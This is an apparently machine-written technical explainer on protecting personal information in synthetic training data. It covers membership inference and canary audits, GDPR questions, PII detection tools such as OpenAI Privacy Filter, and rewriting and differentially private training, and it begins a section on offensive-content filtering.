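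Stronger models also copy personal information if the instruction allows it. Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, asked models to paraphrase invented patient records while preserving every medical fact. In their published example, the paraphrase also keeps the patient's name, date of birth and street address.

Instructions to leave such details out don't always work. Amin and colleagues randomly split records from six public datasets into two halves and had Gemini 3 Flash rewrite only one half, telling it to omit personal information and avoid copying exact sentences. They then searched the rewrites for personal details that belonged to just one person in the whole dataset. In the rewrites of the Postings dataset, they found 121 such details, of which 116 came from the half that the model had rewritten and 5 from the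 other half.

If the model had copied nothing, each match would be equally likely to come from either half. When every match belongs to a different person, a lower limit for the share from the rewritten half, at 95% confidence, is:

lower limit = observed share − √(ln 20 / 2n)

Here n is the number of matches. For Postings, the lower limit is 0.96 − 0.11 = 0.85, which is well above 0.5 and so strong evidence of copying. The published figure is 0.84 because several matches from one person count as weaker evidence than matches from several people. In a dataset of financial documents, the rewrites contained 17 details from the rewritten half and 14 from the other half. The lower limit is about 0.3, so the matches could all be coincidences.

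Counts without such a control group are harder to interpret. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) reports that a detector found personal information in 0.5% to 1.2% of records in corpora generated from private seeds. The researchers treat this as the rate of sensitive-looking content and don't assume that every detection is a real leak. The corpora were made for experiments, so the rate may not hold for the large collections that developers share and reuse.

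Developers can also avoid copying by keeping real records out of the prompt. Lu, Haduong and colleagues had 34 private recordings of calls to a car insurer (*Does Collaborative Human-LM Dialogue Generation Help Information Extraction from Human Dialogues?*, 2023). Their prompts to the generator used a list of facts that such calls cover, including which part of the caller's body was injured, and named the speakers Alice and Bob. Human reviewers edited the output as the generator wrote it. Adding the resulting 235 dialogues to the training data improved a model's accuracy at extracting facts from the real calls by a relative 25%.

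### Details that match a stranger by chance

Amin and colleagues call a coincidental match a phantom disclosure. A generator may produce a real telephone number because it learned from its source data that most numbers have a certain area code, or learned the format of telephone numbers in earlier training. It may also have been trained on web text containing the person's details before it received the source data, in which case it memorised the detail, but not from the source data.

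In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on half of a set of financial documents and generated 100,000 new ones to measure how often personal information appeared in the output. They found 763 personal details that each belonged to one person in the dataset. Of these, 492 came from the half used for training and 271 from the held-out half.

The 271 phantoms are 36% of the matches, but the share of coincidences is probably higher. Chance should produce about as many matches with the training half as with the other half, so training is needed to explain only about 221 matches (492 − 271). The people in these documents are fictitious, so the figures don't show how often a generator would produce a real person's details by chance. They do show that counting matches can greatly overstate how much a generator has leaked, though a person who gets calls because of a coincidental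 match is just as affected.

### Membership inference and canaries

Generated text can expose people without repeating any of their details. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a generator on letters to patients with a particular disease. Anyone who can work out that a patient's letter was in the training data learns that patient's diagnosis. Testing whether a given record was in the training data is called membership inference.

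Attackers usually detect training text by its probability, because a model tends to give a higher probability to text it was trained on. Commonplace sentences also get a high probability, so attackers often compare the model's probabilities with those of reference models trained on similar data.

Auditors test such attacks with canaries, invented records that they plant in the training data. They know which canaries they included, so they can check the attack's results. Zhao and colleagues added the name of a non-existent drug, such as "Mabsartinib", to invented patient records. If a fine-tuned model gives that name a high probability after the rest of the record, the model almost certainly learned the name from the canary. Removing the patients' names and addresses before training gave little protection, because the drug's name stayed in the text.

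Researchers usually report an attack's success as its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the attack scores a randomly chosen training record higher than a randomly chosen record from outside the training data. Suppose three training records score 9, 6 and 3, and three records from outside the training data score 7, 4 and 2. The training record has the higher score in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack gives 1.

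Comparing an attack's results on training records and outside records is only fair if the two groups are otherwise alike. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) shows that some attacks misclassify machine-written text as training data. When the outside records came from GPT-3.5, one attack's AUC fell to 0.39, meaning it usually ranked them above the training records.

### The Canary's Echo

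Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, studied what an attacker can learn from generated text alone, without access to the generator. In place of private text, they used two public datasets, SST-2, with 43,296 excerpts from film reviews, and AG News, with 120,000 news articles. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on each dataset. They then used short templates, such as one asking for a sentence with a positive sentiment, to generate as many records as the original dataset contained. They put about half of 1,000 canaries into the training data, with 12 copies of each in the main experiment.

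Their best attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the generated text and estimates how likely each word is to follow the one before it:

P(word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the previous word + V)

V is the number of different words in the generated text, and adding 1 keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero. A canary's score is the product of these probabilities along its text. The attack then divides this score by the canary's average score on text from four reference models, two of which had trained on that canary. This corrects for canaries that score highly only because they use common phrases.

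The attack reached an AUC of 0.71 on SST-2 and 0.66 on AG News, according to the paper's summary. In the detailed results, it reached 0.74 and 0.68 for canaries taken from the datasets. Attacks that looked for generated records similar to the canary reached only 0.51 to 0.60. An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model for its probabilities reached between 0.91 and almost 1.

With an AUC of 0.7, many individual guesses are wrong, so it also matters how many people an attacker can identify with confidence. When Meeus and colleagues set the threshold so that the attack wrongly flagged only 1% of the outside canaries, it correctly flagged 10% of the included canaries on SST-2 and 5% on AG News, compared with 1% for random guessing.

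Very little of this leakage comes from copied sentences. In a later experiment on SST-2, each 50-word canary contained 49 pairs of adjacent words. On average, 29.6 of these pairs appeared in the generated text if the model had trained on the canary, and 28.0 if it hadn't. Eight-word sequences from a canary almost never appeared in either case. The attack therefore depends on small shifts in how often words occur together, which a search for names and numbers can't find.

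Meeus and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attacker by varying the number of copies of a canary. The attack on generated text did about as well with 16 copies as the attack on the model did with two, a ratio of eight. The ratio was closer to 16 if the attacker could accept only a few false alarms. Repetition only partly explains memorisation, though. In the experiments in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), it accounted for less than 24% of the variation in which personal details could be extracted.

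Auditors often use strange canaries, such as random strings of words, because models memorise them well. A model can't predict a random string from general knowledge of the language, so it has to learn the string itself to lower its loss. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that stranger canaries improved the attack on the model, but they found that the attack on generated text got worse and was no better than guessing for the strangest canaries. A generator writes one word at a time and mostly picks likely words. When the template asks for a film review, the output almost never begins like a random string, so the generator doesn't go on to produce the words it has memorised.

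They therefore designed canaries with an ordinary opening and an unusual ending. On SST-2, canaries that began with 30 words from a real review reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.67 for canaries without a real opening and 0.74 for complete real excerpts. On AG News, a 20-word opening gave the best result, at 0.72, but a 10-word opening did worse than none. An auditor who plants only random strings could wrongly conclude that a generated corpus reveals nothing about its source data.

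The study is a stress test and doesn't estimate an ordinary person's risk. It assumes the attacker knows the training procedure, the template, the sampling settings and all of the private dataset except the canaries. Most people's records also don't appear 12 or 16 times in a dataset.

### Generators that are only prompted

These results concern generators fine-tuned on private text, because the private records must change the model's parameters before they can affect its word choices. Many template pipelines skip this fine-tuning. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, gave an existing model only a persona, a style example and instructions. The figures from *The Canary's Echo* don't apply to such pipelines.

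If the prompt contains no private records, the main concern is what the generator memorised in its original training, but membership inference attacks have found little evidence of such memorisation. Luo, Chen and colleagues tried eight attacks on passages containing e-mail addresses and got average AUCs between 0.50 and 0.60. In *SynBench* (2025), a benchmark for private text generation, however, attacks on generated text tended to succeed more often for datasets that overlapped with the generator's original training data, although the datasets may also have differed in other ways.

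Putting private records in a prompt can expose them more than fine-tuning on them does. Amin and colleagues tried to identify the most unusual source records by comparing each record's embedding with that of its closest rewrite. The AUC was 0.93 for reader comments from the *New York Times* and 0.86 for tweets. A canary test modelled on *The Canary's Echo* gave an AUC of only 0.51 on both datasets, because a rewrite can keep a record's meaning while changing most of its word pairs. In another dataset, a source record and its closest rewrite both described a childcare worker called Richard Hunt, but with different birth dates and parents.

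On that dataset of invented people, the best AUC was 0.73 for rewriting and 0.53 for a fine-tuned generator. The comparison isn't exact because the two methods used different models. Even so, a developer can't assume private records are safe just because the generator was never trained on them.

Outsiders may be able to detect records in a prompt even if no corpus is released. *Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies online services that select stored examples and add them to each prompt. By sending queries, an attacker could often infer whether a text was among those examples, even with only a paraphrase of it. The experiments cover question answering, so they don't measure the risk in data generation.

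### When the law treats generated text as personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. The Council of the European Union (2026) starts from this definition in its draft amendments to the regulation. A person can be identifiable without being named, for instance through a combination of job, town and age. Whether a person is identifiable depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology involved. Information that can't be linked to anyone by such means is anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

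The GDPR's definition of personal data doesn't exempt machine-written text. The information doesn't have to be true either, since the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected. A generated record with a real patient's name and address is therefore personal data, whether the generator memorised the details or copied them. It is less clear whether invented details count when they happen to match a real person. An invented "John Smith" with no other details identifies nobody, but a rare name combined with the right town and employer might identify a real person.

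Whether generated records without such obvious identifiers count as anonymous depends on the circumstances. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, an April 2026 interview from a European project on synthetic health data, two researchers from the assurance company DNV say that generated data can very often count as anonymous. They recommend considering what other information an attacker could obtain, what the attacker would gain and how much effort the attack would take. By these criteria, a copied telephone number would matter much more than the attack in *The Canary's Echo*, which may matter little because few real attackers would know almost the whole private dataset.

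The same corpus can also count as personal data for one holder but not for another. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* reports that the court affirmed such data can be personal data in some circumstances. The case didn't concern generated text, but similar reasoning could apply to it. A developer who still has the private seeds may be able to trace a generated record back to a patient, while someone who downloads the corpus can't.

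In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, changing the GDPR's definition of personal data to say that whether data is personal depends on who holds it. A Council draft dated 20 February 2026 removed the new definition, according to IAPP. The compromise text of 21 May also left it out, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). On 11 June the proposal was still before the Council, so the existing definition and the court's interpretation of it still applied.

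## Finding and replacing personal information

Developers can detect and replace personal information in the seeds, the generated records or both. Detection is the harder part, because a name that the detector misses stays in the corpus however well the program replaces the others.

### Detectors in layers

Pattern matching needs the least compute. A regular expression describes the shape of a piece of text, which for an e-mail address might be some letters, an @ sign, more letters and a dot. This works for anything with a fixed format, but different kinds of information can have the same format, so a 16-digit number may be a payment card number or an order number.

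A checksum can often separate the two. Payment card numbers follow the Luhn rule, which doubles every second digit starting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The total must be a multiple of ten. The short number 2683 passes because 4 + 6 + 7 + 3 = 20, while 2684 gives 21 and fails. Only one random number in ten passes, so the rule removes about 90% of the false hits.

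When a number has no checksum, nearby words can help identify it. Airbnb's engineers described their system in a blog post on 17 November 2026, and FORSMILE's *Airbnbの「AI学習の前に個人情報を消す仕組み」* (2026) describes it in detail in Japanese. Airbnb's gift card numbers, payment card numbers and listing numbers can all look alike, but the word "listing" nearby usually shows which kind a number is. Presidio, the open-source library that Airbnb built on, checks such words one at a time, so the phrase "gift card" had no effect, and "card" alone also matched next to payment card numbers. The engineers added a check for whole phrases and gave it more weight than single words.

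Names have no fixed format, so detectors need a model to find them. A name recogniser marks the people and places in a sentence. Airbnb began with spaCy, a fast standard tool, but its label for places covers all cities and landmarks, which don't identify a person the way an address with a house number does. The engineers switched to GLiNER, a recogniser that takes a description of what to look for. Precision, the share of marked items that are correct, rose for names and addresses, although Airbnb published no figures. NVIDIA's *GLiNER-PII Model Overview* describes a version that covers more than 55 categories and gives a confidence score for each hit.

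A token classifier is trained to label each token in a text as part of an identifier or not. It can use the surrounding passage, so it may recognise a date as somebody's birthday.

None of these methods reliably catches a detail that identifies someone only by implication. NVIDIA's *Introducing NeMo Anonymizer* gives the example of a text from which a program has removed "Seattle" but not the Space Needle or the ferries. NVIDIA's system uses language models to look for such clues. One part uses questions to try to recover the protected fact from the edited text. If it succeeds, it explains which clues revealed the fact, and another part rewrites them. A judge then checks the result for fluency, coherence and any leaks that the questions didn't cover. This process takes several model calls per record. If the model runs on another company's server, the developer also has to send that company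 the text that needs protecting.

Most systems combine methods. *Introducing Rampart* (Groot and Coristine, 2026) describes a filter that the US government's National Design Studio built to run in a web browser. The filter uses regular expressions for Social Security and other ID numbers, and a small language model for names and street addresses.

If one detector finds 90% of identifiers and another finds 80%, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 2% (0.1 × 0.2). In practice the errors are related, because an unusual name is hard for every detector, so they will miss more than 2%. Using both detectors also produces more false alarms than using either one alone.

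### OpenAI Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a token classifier that anyone can download. De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explain how it works in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026). The filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each token, so it can run on a laptop. The team started with a small text-generating model, replaced its output layer with one that assigns labels, and let each token draw on the text both before and after it. The filter labels a whole text in one pass, which is much faster than writing out a corrected version.

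It has eight categories:

- names of private people, including usernames
- addresses
- e-mail addresses
- telephone numbers
- web and IP addresses
- dates, such as a date of birth
- account numbers
- secrets, such as passwords and access keys

Each of the eight categories has four labels, which mark a token as the beginning, middle, end or whole of an identifier. A label for ordinary text brings the total to 33. In "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", "Ben" begins a name and "Morgan" ends it, "lives" and "at" are ordinary text, and "12", "3rd" and "St." begin, continue and end an address.

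The filter doesn't simply take the likeliest label for each token, because the results might not fit together. Suppose it gives these probabilities, with all others at zero:

- "Ben": 0.6 for the beginning of a name, 0.3 for a complete name, 0.1 for ordinary text
- "Morgan": 0.5 for ordinary text, 0.45 for the end of a name, 0.05 for a complete name

The filter uses the Viterbi algorithm to find the highest-scoring sequence of labels in which every identifier that begins also ends. Choosing the most likely label for each word separately would begin a name at "Ben" and never end it. The sequence "beginning, end" scores 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27, and "complete name, ordinary text" scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so the filter marks "Ben Morgan" as one name.

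The same step lets users trade precision against recall, the share of true identifiers that the filter finds. Six settings add a bonus or penalty for starting, continuing or ending an identifier, or for staying in ordinary text. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.3 of being a name and 0.7 of being ordinary text. By default, the filter would not mark it. A bonus that triples the score for starting a name raises 0.3 to 0.9, which is above 0.7, so the filter marks the word. With this bonus, the filter finds more real names but also marks more ordinary words.

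The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the data. When Airbnb processes raw text for training, it sets its detectors to allow more false alarms, because a miss can expose someone while a false alarm only changes a harmless word. For data that people have already checked, its teams can accept a few more misses to avoid needless changes.

### How many identifiers the filter misses

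De Bourcy and colleagues tested the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of generated texts in six languages. Its precision was 0.940 and its recall 0.980. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.960. The team counted tokens, but if the same rates held for whole identifiers, the filter would find 980 of every 1,000 and miss 20. It would also raise about 63 false alarms, since it would flag about 1,043 items and 94% of them would be real identifiers.

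OpenAI also reports a corrected score of 0.974. The filter had marked about 10,000 items that the benchmark's labels didn't include but that GPT-5.4 judged to be genuine, and people confirmed this judgement on a small sample. The team stopped counting these items as false alarms, which barely changed recall. It also tried reviewing items that the benchmark labelled and the filter missed, but GPT-5.4 agreed with people only 85% of the time, so the team made no correction there. The correction could therefore only raise the filter's score.

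Recall was much lower in other tests. De Bourcy and colleagues generated short English examples to test how much the filter relies on context. A clue such as "my home landline number" came before the identifier, came after it or was left out.

| Test | Recall | Missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.980 | 20 |
| Clue before the identifier | 0.863 | 137 |
| Clue after the identifier | 0.705 | 295 |
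| No clue | 0.584 | 416 |

The loss depends on the kind of identifier. Without a clue, recall fell from 0.919 to 0.318 for telephone numbers and from 0.894 to 0.220 for dates, but only from 1.000 to 0.962 for e-mail addresses, because their format makes them recognizable. Recall for addresses was only 0.414 even with a clue in front.

The size of these effects matters for dialogues. When an agent asks for a telephone number, the customer often replies with only digits, and only the previous message shows what they are. A script that sends the filter one message at a time would leave out that context. The filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, so the script doesn't need to separate the messages.

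Even in a complete text, the filter can miss personal information if the clue that identifies it is far away. In another test, a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance grew. De Bourcy and colleagues think this happened because the training data contained too few such cases. The filter's design probably contributes too, because each of its eight layers uses only the 128 tokens on either side of a token, so a clue more than about 1,000 tokens away can't affect the label.

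The filter scored lowest overall on SPY, a set of generated medical and legal questions, with a precision of 0.414, a recall of 0.795 and an F1 score of 0.545. SPY labels only details about the person asking, so when the filter marks another person's name, as it was trained to do, the result counts as a false positive. SPY also contains unusual types of account number. Fine-tuning on 1% of SPY's training data raised the filter's F1 score to 0.879, and fine-tuning on 10% raised it to 0.962. Much of the original gap therefore came from different rules about what to mark. A developer with different rules can expect a similar drop, and can probably fix most of it by labelling a modest number of examples.

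Results were also weaker in languages other than English. With the clue placed first, recall in eleven languages ranged from 0.715 for Turkish to 0.821 for Korean, compared with 0.956 for English. The team doesn't explain why this English figure differs from the 0.863 in the table, although both come from 1,181 examples of the same kind. In longer texts, recall ranged from 0.801 for Hausa to 0.931 for Portuguese. FORSMILE notes that a chart in Airbnb's post also shows weaker detection of Japanese names and places. Airbnb reports its results separately for each language and type of identifier because an overall score would hide such gaps.

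Unusual formats cause further misses. Recall was 0.674 for numbers spelled out in words and 0.631 for identifiers with odd spacing. Both can occur in generated telephone calls, where a caller might read out "two six eight, seven two two".

These figures are for single identifiers, but a record often holds several. If a booking contains five identifiers and the errors are unrelated, a filter with a recall of 0.98 removes all five from 90% of such bookings, while one with a recall of 0.584 does so for only 7%.

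### Invented people look like real ones

Almost all names in a private e-mail archive belong to real people, while most names in a generated corpus are invented. No detector can distinguish the two from the text alone. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter gives an example in which the filter masks the telephone number and e-mail address in an e-mail from an invented Maya Chen, even though the number comes from a range that American telephone companies reserve for fiction and the address uses a domain that exists only for examples.

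Suppose a corpus of customer-service dialogues contains a million names, of which 1,000 belong to real people whose details the generator memorised or copied. A filter with a recall of 0.98 would find 980 of those and 979,020 invented ones, so only one hit in a thousand would be a leak. Every hit would count as correct on a benchmark like PII-Masking-300k, because its texts are generated and its labels treat invented people as real. High precision on such a benchmark therefore doesn't mean that the filter has found real people.

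Developers usually have information about their pipeline that a detector lacks. If the prompts contained private records, a program can search the output for details from those records, as Amin and colleagues did. If a program chose the characters' names from a list, any other name is worth checking. A payment card number that fails the Luhn check almost certainly doesn't belong to a working card.

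These checks are more useful for filtering the seeds than the output, because a hit in real source material usually refers to a real person, and the generator can't copy details that were removed from its input. But filtering the seeds doesn't help with details the generator memorised in its original training, and the developer rarely has a list of those to compare with. The simplest solution is to treat every name as possibly real and replace it.

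Before releasing the insurance calls from their DialGen system, Lu and colleagues swapped each name for another that usually belongs to the same gender. A program had invented the original names, but ChatGPT, which generated the calls, might have added true details about a real person with the same name. They then tested a model that extracts the facts of a call. Its F1 score for the whole call was 76.2 on the renamed dialogues and 76.9 on the originals, and its score for individual turns was slightly higher on the renamed ones. Renaming therefore had little effect on extraction, although a caller's injuries and car damage don't depend much on the caller's name. The swap also left any real address or telephone number in the data, attached to a different name.

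### Dropping, masking or replacing

Dropping the whole record is the safest response when a detector finds personal information, because it also removes anything the detector missed in that record. This is sensible for records that contain a password, which are rare and dangerous. It works badly for names, because it removes some kinds of record far more often than others. Almost every booking or insurance claim contains a name, while few algebra questions do, so dropping every record with a name would leave hardly any bookings or claims.

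Masking with placeholders keeps the record but replaces each identifier with a tag such as PRIVATE_PERSON, so people who check the output can see at once what the program removed. In Maya Chen's e-mail to Jordan, however, the greeting and the signature contain the same tag after masking, so a reader can't tell that there are two people. The filter also masks a product's launch date, which identifies nobody.

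A student model trained on text containing these tags may learn to write them itself. Airbnb's engineers give a similar reason for avoiding tags: they signal that something is missing, and a model can learn that signal as a pattern. By default, Presidio replaces personal information with tags or leaves gaps. Most of the engineers' work on the replacement stage went into making the output read like natural text.

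Surrogate replacement substitutes invented names for real ones. Unlike placeholder tags, invented names help hide the real names that the filter misses. If a filter misses 20 names out of 1,000 and replaces the rest with tags, the 20 real names are the only ones left and anyone can pick them out. If it replaces the rest with invented names, a reader who picks a name at random has a 2% chance of finding a real one. This protection is weaker against someone who can look the names up.

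Surrogates need to be consistent, so if Jordan appears in the greeting and again in the last line, both mentions should become the same invented name. But if Jordan became the same invented name in all of a company's datasets, anyone could use that name to link the records. Airbnb's program meets both needs by calculating each surrogate from the real value and a secret that changes with every run. A name therefore gets the same surrogate throughout one run and a different one in the next, and the company never stores a table that matches real names to invented ones.

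The surrogate must also not belong to someone else. For telephone numbers, Airbnb keeps the real country and area codes and invents the rest, which makes the number realistic but could produce a stranger's number. If an identifier's format includes values that will never be issued, the program picks one of those. Some values should stay as they are. Airbnb keeps links to its own site because its models need them, but replaces links to other sites.

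Teams can forget to run the cleaning program, so Airbnb's pipeline marks each cleaned dataset, and the mark passes to any model trained on it. Airbnb designed its release process to block models without the mark.

### A test with planted drug names

In October 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared six ways of training a model on sensitive records and measured what leaked and what the model learned. They used the program Synthea to create 5,000 medical records of artificial patients. They then made 100 canaries by copying the format and medical history of existing records, inventing an identity for each and adding an invented drug. They divided the canaries into five groups of 20 and put 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 copies of each into the training data, which then held 7,340 records, including 2,340 canary records.

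They trained two models, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B-Base and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-20b, and kept an untrained copy of each for comparison. These were the six treatments:

- Direct fine-tuning used the records as they were.
- Scrubbing replaced the identifiers that Privacy Filter found with placeholders.
- Goldfish left about a quarter of the tokens out of the training loss. The choice depends on the surrounding text, so every copy of a record omits the same ones.
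- Differentially private training limited the influence of each record and added noise.
- Plain rewriting had a language model paraphrase each record and keep every medical fact.
- Privacy-aware rewriting also told the model to replace any rare or distinctive detail with a plausible invented one and leave common details alone.

To measure leakage, the researchers gave each trained model a canary record up to the invented drug. They ranked the drug's name by probability against 6,300 invented names that were never in the data. A measure called exposure turns the rank r into bits:

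exposure = log₂ 6,301 − log₂ r

A name ranked first has an exposure of 12.62 bits, and one ranked 100th has 5.98. Random ranks would give an average exposure of about 1.44 bits. The table shows the average exposure and how often the planted name ranked first. GPT-5.5 did the rewriting.

| Treatment | Exposure, Qwen | Ranked first, Qwen | Exposure, gpt-oss | Ranked first, gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
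| Direct fine-tuning | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| Scrubbing | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Goldfish | 10.38 | 53% | 8.90 | 37% |
| Plain rewriting | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
| Privacy-aware rewriting | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| Differentially private training | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |
| No training | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |

Scrubbing did almost nothing to hide the drug. Privacy-aware rewriting brought exposure close to the untrained model's level, but only with a strong rewriter. When the small Qwen3.5-4B rewrote the data for the Qwen student, the privacy instruction lowered exposure only from 7.85 to 6.94.

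To measure capability, Zhao and colleagues tested how well the trained models predicted unseen records and the last drug in each one. Direct fine-tuning did best. Privacy-aware rewriting ranked above plain rewriting on both privacy and capability for both student models, even though replacing details could make the data less useful. The main comparison uses ranks, which don't show how far apart the methods are, but separate measurements show that privacy-aware rewriting fell only slightly short of direct fine-tuning in capability. All the experiments used one random seed and one kind of record, so small differences could change in a repeat.

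Repetition made leakage much worse. With direct fine-tuning, the Qwen model completed a record with the right invented drug 16% of the time after training on one copy, and 99% of the time after 64. With scrubbing, the figures were 7% and 94%. With Goldfish, the rate levelled off at 30% to 40%. The larger gpt-oss produced the right drug about once in 37,000 attempts after one copy, but 69% of the time after 64. Each repetition level used different canaries, and some names are harder to learn than others, so the overall rise is more informative than the exact differences between levels.

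Under privacy-aware rewriting, most canaries were no more likely to appear than in the untrained model. The jumps at 16 and 64 copies each came from a single canary. On Qwen, the canary that leaked at 16 copies appeared 0.5% of the time, while the next most likely appeared about once in 100 billion attempts. The average therefore doesn't show that the risk was concentrated in one patient.

Duplicated records are especially risky to rewrite because the rewriter handles each copy separately. If it misses the distinctive detail in 1% of its rewrites, the chance that the detail remains somewhere in the data is 1% for a record with one copy and 47% for a record with 64. Removing duplicates before rewriting would lower the risk and save model calls.

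Zhao and colleagues also found that rewriting each record five times and training once on every version did no better than training five times on one rewrite. Summarising a record and then expanding the summary gave no consistent benefit either. They used GPT-5.6 as a judge to rate the rewritten records for privacy and quality. Its privacy ratings largely matched the leakage measured after training (rank correlation 0.89), so they could be used to spot likely leakage before training a model. Its quality ratings were negatively correlated with the capability of the trained models (−0.64), so a developer who chose a rewriter by those ratings might pick one of the worse ones.

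Privacy Filter has no category for drugs, so it was not built to catch the secret planted in the scrubbing test. Scrubbing should prevent trained models from reproducing patients' names and addresses, but the researchers did not test whether the models did so. The study therefore doesn't show that scrubbing fails at its intended purpose. Even so, a rare treatment or illness left in the text can identify someone to people who know them.

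In the published example, the filter removed a patient's name, address and Social Security number but left her date of birth, although date of birth is one of the categories it covers.

Using an invented drug as the secret may also favour privacy-aware rewriting, which instructs the model to look for rare details. A combination of common details is harder to spot. In one published rewrite, GPT-5.5 changed a patient's name, age and address and removed the invented drug. But it kept most of her other problems, including obesity, a miscarriage, heart disease and insecure housing, so someone who knew her might still recognise her.

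Rewriting can also damage the facts. The same rewrite changed her heart bypass to a different procedure. Another rewrite replaced the invented drug Mabsartinib with imatinib, a real drug mainly used for leukaemia, in the record of a patient whose only problems were high blood pressure and tooth decay. A student trained on such records learns false medical information, and the study's measures of capability might not reveal this. That would be a serious fault in a medical assistant, but it might not matter if the student only needs to learn the layout of a record.

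### What differential privacy guarantees

Scrubbing and rewriting depend on someone recognising a sensitive detail. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting how much any one record can affect the result of training. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ in a single record. Training is differentially private if, for every possible set of results,

P(result | D) ≤ e^ε × P(result | D′) + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε means that the two cases look more alike. The δ allows for a small probability that the limit fails. With ε at 0 and δ at 0, the record would make no difference at all, and the model could learn nothing from any record.

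The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Abadi and colleagues published in 2016. In ordinary training, each record contributes a gradient, a list of numbers that says how to change the model's parameters to fit that record better. DP-SGD changes each training step in two ways:

1. The program calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceeds a set length. If the limit is 1, a gradient of length 5 becomes one of length 1, and a gradient of length 0.4 stays the same.
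2. It adds the gradients together and then adds random noise, large enough to obscure the contribution of any one record.

A separate calculation tracks the total privacy lost over the whole run. An unusual record, such as one with an invented drug, tends to have a long gradient because the model predicts it badly, so shortening reduces its influence the most. The model can still learn common patterns because many records push it in the same direction. DP-SGD makes learning slower and less accurate, and in Zhao and colleagues' comparison it ranked lower on capability than most of the other trained methods.

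Their main experiment used ε = 8 and δ = 0.00001. This is a weak guarantee because e⁸ is about 2,981, so a result with a probability of 1 in 10,000 without a patient's record could have a probability of about 30% with it. The measured leakage was far lower than the guarantee allows, and close to that of the untrained model. The guarantee covers the worst case, including attackers who know every other record, and real attacks are usually much less successful. But the low leakage was measured in one experiment and is not guaranteed.

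The privacy guarantee in this experiment covers one training record, but one person may have several. If a patient has k records, or one record appears k times, the limit for all of them together grows to kε. For the canaries with 64 copies, the limit is 512, which is too large to guarantee any meaningful privacy. DP-SGD still kept the chance of reproducing those drugs below 1 in 100 billion, but the bound does not guarantee that result. A developer who wants to protect people who appear many times has to limit the influence of each person instead of each record.

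The protection carries over to whatever people later do with the model. If a developer trains a generator with DP-SGD, the same guarantee covers every dialogue it generates, no matter how many. This holds only if the private records aren't also used in the prompts or later filtering. The guarantee also doesn't cover details the generator memorised in its original training, or generated details that happen to match a real person.

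Researchers have trained text generators with DP-SGD, and have also developed private methods for selecting text from models available only through a paid service. Zhao and colleagues instead applied DP-SGD to the final model, so their results don't show how good a privately trained generator's text would be. Their rewriting methods have no formal privacy guarantee, because each rewritten record comes from a single real one and may carry over any part of it.

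## Filtering offensive and harmful content

A record without personal details may still be unfit for training. A generator can copy an insult from a seed, write slurs for a hostile persona or explain how to make a weapon. Offensive text insults people or is obscene, while harmful text, which is often polite, helps someone do damage. Developers use four kinds of filter, roughly from cheapest to most expensive: word lists, toxicity classifiers, moderation services and guard models.

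### Word lists

A program compares the words in a record with a list of banned words. The only threshold is the number of matches allowed, which is usually zero. This takes almost no compute, but it ignores how a word is used. *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (2021) lists sentences that contain commonly banned words. Some are harmless, such as a report that a man called a woman a "terrorist" when they first met.

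Word lists can contain odd entries. When Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) ran two lists on web pages in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, "married to" was among the five most frequent matches for one of them. Word lists also miss hostility expressed in ordinary words, such as "People like you shouldn't be allowed to vote."

### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is usually a small model trained on comments that people have labelled. It takes a sentence or a comment and returns a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely people are to find the text toxic. To choose a threshold for removing text, a developer can label a sample of the corpus and calculate the filter's recall and false-positive rate (the share of harmless records it flags) at each possible threshold.

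Classifiers disagree because their training data reflects different ideas of what is toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier used a threshold of 0.8 for two common classifiers, Perspective and profanity-check. Perspective flagged 459 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, so a threshold that suits one classifier may not suit another. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the 2,649 sentences that a third classifier flagged.

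### Moderation services

A moderation service runs a classifier on its provider's servers. The developer sends a text and gets back scores for a fixed set of categories, such as hate or violence, and usually an overall flag. *Can Small Language Models Handle Context-Summarized Multi-Turn Customer-Service QA?* (Cooray, Sumanathilaka and Raju, 2026) used OpenAI's service on generated conversations between a bank and its customers. After GPT-4.1 improved the agent's answers, the service flagged potentially offensive ones for removal.

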